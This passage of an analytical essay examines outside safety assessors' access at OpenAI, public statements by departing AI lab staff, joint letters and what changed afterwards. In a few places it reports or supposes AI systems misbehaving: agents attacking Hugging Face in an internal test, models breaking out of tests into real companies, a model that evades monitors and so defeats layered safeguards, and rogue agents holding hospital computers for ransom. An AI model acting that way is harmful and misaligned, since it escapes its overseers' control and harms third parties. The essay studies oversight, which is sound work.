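| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one training run | No Slack | Not stated | Confidential material | Yes, after redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and safety-case documents | No Slack | Approved researchers | Confidential material | Yes, except results on internal-only models |
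| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | No Slack | Not stated | Confidential material | Yes, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. If that applies to METR, OpenAI could refuse to approve Greenblatt.

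### Why it matters who may talk to an evaluator

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thought that only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees. She also objected that the assessors had no access to Slack, where they could have seen what staff told one another, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

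Suppose five of a company's 200 researchers know that a safeguard often fails. An evaluator who interviews 20 researchers at random has about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero, perhaps just because managers pick people who explain things well. If anyone may approach the evaluator, and each of the five independently has a one in four chance of doing so, the chance that at least one comes forward is about 76%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to one in 20, that falls to about 23%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few dismissals could weaken an evaluation even if its formal terms stayed the same.

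Apollo's rule that an employee's word alone is not enough for publication creates a further obstacle. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, an improvement on the summer's terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated more simply that, except where noted, none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions.

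Developers have sound reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator that works with several competing companies learns their secrets, and its security may be weaker than theirs. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify keeping model designs and customer data from evaluators, but they are a much weaker reason to bar a worried employee from talking to Apollo in private, since Apollo could keep the conversation as confidential as the training data OpenAI already shows it.

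### Altman's pledge and the White House accord

On 12 September Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The November terms fall well short of that. The assessors don't have Slack access, and those who can talk to staff can't freely choose whom they meet. thezvi adds that none of them is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

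Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Both made these criticisms after losing their jobs, but the published terms support what they said.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but Anthropic had already given METR broader access by then. The three researchers had also written in their letter that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with independent auditors, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI instead signed up all four assessors less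 than seven weeks after the dismissals became public.

When OpenAI announced the programme, it cited a weaker commitment than Altman's. ITPro quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord in September. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. thezvi thought the November terms plausibly satisfied the accord.

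Both companies therefore selected their evaluators and entered into agreements with them voluntarily. An official investigator has a stronger position, because a subpoena can require a company to hand over messages and name witnesses. Nolan reported that California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, over cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Officials may still need an evaluator's help to understand a company's answers.

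## Public statements by departing and current staff

An employee who has raised concerns with managers, regulators or evaluators without success can still speak publicly. Her statement may contain a fact that others can check, a judgement of the company's priorities, or a forecast of danger. Many statements combine all three, but readers have to test each differently. Anyone who sees a contract can confirm that it contains a particular clause. The reliability of a judgement depends on how much of the company the employee could see and what she expects a careful company to do. A forecast of human extinction is the hardest to use because nobody can confirm it in time to act on it.

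### Facts, judgements and forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, disclosed the most checkable fact, which was the exit terms he had refused. His loss of confidence in the company was a judgement, but a Vox reporter could confirm the terms by reading such an agreement.

Jan Leike resigned the following month, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). This was the judgement of a manager who had been losing arguments over his budget. His complaint about a shortage of computing power was easier to check, and six people later supported it.

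Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. His opinion deserved attention because assessing readiness was his job, but there is no agreed test of readiness.

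In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig expected the company to abandon those promises because advertising would give it a strong financial incentive to.

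Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that domestic surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but her main complaint was that the company had acted too quickly.

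Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February and published a much vaguer letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He said people within the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision, model or manager, and he praised his colleagues warmly.

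Jacob Coxon's post in September drew far more attention than any of these. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of the post, including the sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

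Coxon's criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. He also claimed that executives were more frightened in private than they admitted in public, though Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* noted that nobody could independently verify this.

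People who still worked at Anthropic supported part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern increased with employees' seniority, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Both spoke for themselves, but a news report on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva presented Hubinger's figure as a warning from Anthropic.

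The most recent statement came from Shaya Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, in a letter to his old colleagues. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reported on 2 December that he doubted Anthropic could influence its rivals by example while the companies lacked trust, communication and shared standards. This challenges Amodei's idea of a race to the top. Zarkesh may be too pessimistic about written rules, since OpenAI acknowledged parallels between its framework and Anthropic's even though the two companies hardly trusted each other. His doubts are more convincing for steps that require sacrifice, such as a pause, which a rival would copy only if it believed others would keep to it.

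### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson made the most developed argument in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. In September, apparently while still at OpenAI, he posted that the company was changing by the day but that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough", according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*

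Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, so it relies on failures to learn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Those failures become more serious as models become more capable. A chatbot that gives a bad answer does limited damage, but Robinson asked readers to imagine rogue agents that work like a team of hackers, never sleep, and hold a hospital's computers for ransom. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, no one could repair the mistake in a later version.

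Robinson concluded that developers need "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He said they should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. He did not think specific rules or new laws would be enough, because he saw the problem as one of culture. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, in a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted developers to draw on safety experts from aviation and nuclear power, and to develop new science for keeping autonomous systems under control.

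Suppose a company's agents get into a dangerous situation 200 times a year, and its only safeguard fails in one situation out of 100. The company should expect two failures a year. If it adds two equally good safeguards and all three fail independently, they will fail together about once in a million situations, and the chance of this happening in a given year is about 0.02%. But if a single cause, such as a model that has learned to evade monitors, defeats all three in one situation out of 1,000, the yearly chance rises to about 18%. Extra safeguards help much less if the model can defeat them all in the same way, so Robinson's call for new science matters at least as much as his call for experienced staff.

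One fair objection to Robinson's comparison is that aviation and nuclear power also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* noted that their methods came out of disasters that killed thousands. Robinson could answer that AI companies can borrow those lessons without repeating the disasters. Another objection is that real use reveals faults that testers miss, so a company that waited for near-perfection would find some of them later.

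The attack on Hugging Face, one of Robinson's main examples, came from an internal test, so postponing a product launch would not have prevented it. But OpenAI ran that test much as he described, requiring full monitoring only after the agents had attacked someone.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). The company also said it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It did not defend trial and error. OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents, which fits Robinson's account of a company that fixes problems after they occur. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the company's position, because staff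 acted on test results before any customer had the model.

### Two joint letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. *A Right to Warn* asked for conditions in which other people could safely describe a particular danger or accuse a particular manager, though it did neither itself.

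The signatories asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to create a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest to accept, because each employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

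*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed the letter at first, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. By 9 September, the number had passed 1,300.

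Signing was safer in 2026 because senior people signed too. Worried researchers could also see how many colleagues agreed with them, which they may not have known before. But a letter that an executive can sign comfortably probably requires little of his company. The signatories addressed the government, and a co-founder could support the letter without postponing anything. Jasmine Wang guessed that signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. If she was right, about nine in ten employees had not signed, whether because they disagreed, worried about their jobs or never got round to it.

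### Leverage before leaving

Frontier developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers. When one resigns, the company loses unwritten knowledge, which may go to a rival. Staff therefore have some power over their employer as long as they can withhold work or knowledge it needs.

Suppose launching a model this month is worth $50 million more to a company than waiting, and each researcher who quits would cost it $5 million in hiring and lost time. One researcher's threat to resign wouldn't change the decision, but if a dozen made the threat and managers believed them, launching would cost $60 million and the company should wait. These figures are invented, but they help explain why OpenAI's staff could bring back Altman in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together, a threat that the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not make.

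The employees with the most leverage over a launch often don't object to it. A launch depends heavily on pretraining researchers, so a group of them could delay it by refusing to continue. If a capability tester resigns over the same launch, the company may lose someone who was slowing the launch down. Testers have more leverage when a framework or law requires their results before release, but managers can sometimes replace them or accept a less thorough report.

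Financial incentives make collective action harder. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. Few people will do the same while their employer prepares a share listing that could make them rich. Coxon kept a financial interest in the industry through his equity in OpenAI, but he gave up his Anthropic equity to speak when he did.

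### What changed afterwards

The table lists what is known to have happened after each statement. Because a change that followed a statement may have had another cause, the table also gives the most likely alternative explanations.

| Statement | What followed | When | Area affected | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, spring 2024 | OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity | Within a week of Vox's report | Contracts | Legal risk; Leike's exit the same week |
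| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee | 11 days later | Oversight | A new flagship model entering training; pressure since the 2023 board crisis |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Anthropic limited its non-disparagement terms; senators proposed a federal bill; California passed SB 53 | Later in 2024; May 2025; September 2025 | Contracts and laws | OpenAI's exit papers; the SEC complaint; wider worry about AI |
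| Brundage, October 2024 | No known change | – | – | – |
| Hitzig and Kalinowski, early 2026 | No known change | – | – | – |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | 15 days later | Company policy, in the less cautious direction | A rewrite that was probably well under way |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Within weeks | Possibly training | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents |
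| Coxon, September 2026 | Amodei called for slower development; Bernie Sanders promised a bill | Within days | Debate | METR's report; the July letter; anger over data centres |
| Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI agreed terms with four outside assessors | In November | Oversight | Altman's promise in September |
| Zarkesh, December 2026 | Too recent to judge | – | – | – |

OpenAI's retreat over its exit terms is the clearest effect of these public statements. The evidence was a document the company could not deny, and OpenAI could easily fix the problem itself. Leike's resignation drew more attention that week, but without Kokotajlo's refusal and Vox's reporting, the public would not have known of a specific clause for OpenAI to withdraw. Without them, the company would very probably not have written to its former employees that month.

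Legislation took longer and had more causes. The federal bill resembles *A Right to Warn* in several ways, including a ban on contracts that waive a worker's right to report a danger. Its sponsors had also seen the SEC complaint, and whistleblower lawyers had wanted similar protections for years. The letter probably helped by turning one company's scandal into a list of requests that legislators could use.

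Coxon's resignation post influenced public debate. It drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders promised a bill, according to Huamani (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen took up the resignation as part of its own campaign, in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

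Coxon had revealed no secrets, and he attributed the reaction to timing, Gizmodo reported. Lichtenberg suggests that data centres, which were barely a political issue when Leike resigned, had made the public more willing to listen. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. Lichtenberg also mentions the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

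Coxon's influence on Amodei is harder to establish. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and Coxon read it, was shocked, and resigned within days. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. METR's report could have influenced both men. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had also warned just before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and had supported voluntary steps to slow down. Anthropic's co-founders had signed the July letter. Amodei probably held his view already, but Coxon may have affected when Amodei published it and how many people paid attention.

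There is no good evidence that any of these statements stopped a particular release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks after Coxon's post, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after Robinson's essay. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests by people who still worked there. Public criticism may have made executives more afraid of another failure and so more willing to act on those tests, but nobody involved has said so.

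### Objections and replies

Critics complain that many of these statements are too vague to be useful. Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and PC Gamer joked that perhaps his shares had just vested. Sharma partly explained the lack of detail in a footnote, saying that he had written two more detailed internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and one on transparency and accountability inside Anthropic, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

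That is a good reason to leave out the documents but a weaker reason to leave out the complaint, since Anthropic had promised in 2024 that its non-disparagement terms would not stop staff from raising safety concerns. He could probably have said in general terms what sort of pressure he meant. Coxon's case also shows that some general warnings don't hide a secret.

Another objection is that people who resign in protest are not typical. Those who enjoyed their time at a company rarely publish an essay about leaving it. *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on calv.info by a former employee, is a largely favourable exception that praises the company for making decisions quickly and changing direction as soon as it learned something new. Robinson blamed much the same speed for OpenAI's failures. The two former employees describe the company's way of working similarly but disagree about whether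 it is a good way to build dangerous technology, so bias may affect how leavers judge a company more than how they describe it.

The selection also works the other way, because some critics never go public. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly after criticising it in a message to colleagues. Statements by current staff are a further check on the accounts of those who left. Besides Hubinger and Marks, Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, so the worry is not confined to people who quit.

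More seriously, surviving the next decade would do little to show which forecasts were right. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Hubinger is right about a 10% risk over ten years and that a sceptic is right about a 0.1% risk. If humanity survives the decade, she should still think there is about a 47% chance that Hubinger was right, because he also thought survival was much more likely than not. The estimates also vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while some serious researchers put it near zero.

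Forecasts with nearer dates help only if people can agree on what would make them true. Coxon thought events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. In 2028, people would probably still be arguing about whether that had happened. Examining the reasons behind a forecast is more useful. Marks, for example, pointed out that models from several developers had broken out of tests and into real companies without instructions to do so. Anyone can check that, and it supports the view that developers do not reliably control their models, but it is far from establishing a 10% chance of extinction.

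The computer scientist Cal Newport objected to the conduct of Anthropic's staff as well as their risk estimates. He found it stunning that people could say they were building something so deadly and show no interest in stopping. Marks had explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is a better explanation of the behaviour than a justification for it, since an employee who stays despite believing the risk is 10% needs some reason to think her own work lowers it.

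### Leaving or staying

When employees worried about safety leave, the company loses the staff most likely to object to the next launch. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. Gizmodo has since compared leading safety there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. Each new safety leader has to win the trust of the people who run launches.

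Hirschman analysed this choice between leaving ("exit") and speaking up ("voice") in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Those who care most about quality tend to leave first, which weakens the complaints of those who remain. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, although that person can use the threat only once.

Hirschman saw a further difficulty when an organisation harms people outside it. A researcher who fears that her employer will cause a catastrophe remains exposed to it after she resigns, unlike a customer who can escape a bad car by buying another make. She therefore has a stronger reason to stay and try to prevent it. The same reasoning can keep her there indefinitely, because her presence seems more important as the company becomes more dangerous, even if nobody has acted on her advice for years.

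According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a deeper change in OpenAI's thinking, but found that nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Leike left OpenAI but continued his safety research at Anthropic, while Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Whether staying is worthwhile depends a good deal on the job. Safety staff at OpenAI ran tests that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which they could do only from inside. No resignation is known to have had that effect. But a pretraining researcher whose objections are ignored helps build the next model for as long as she stays.
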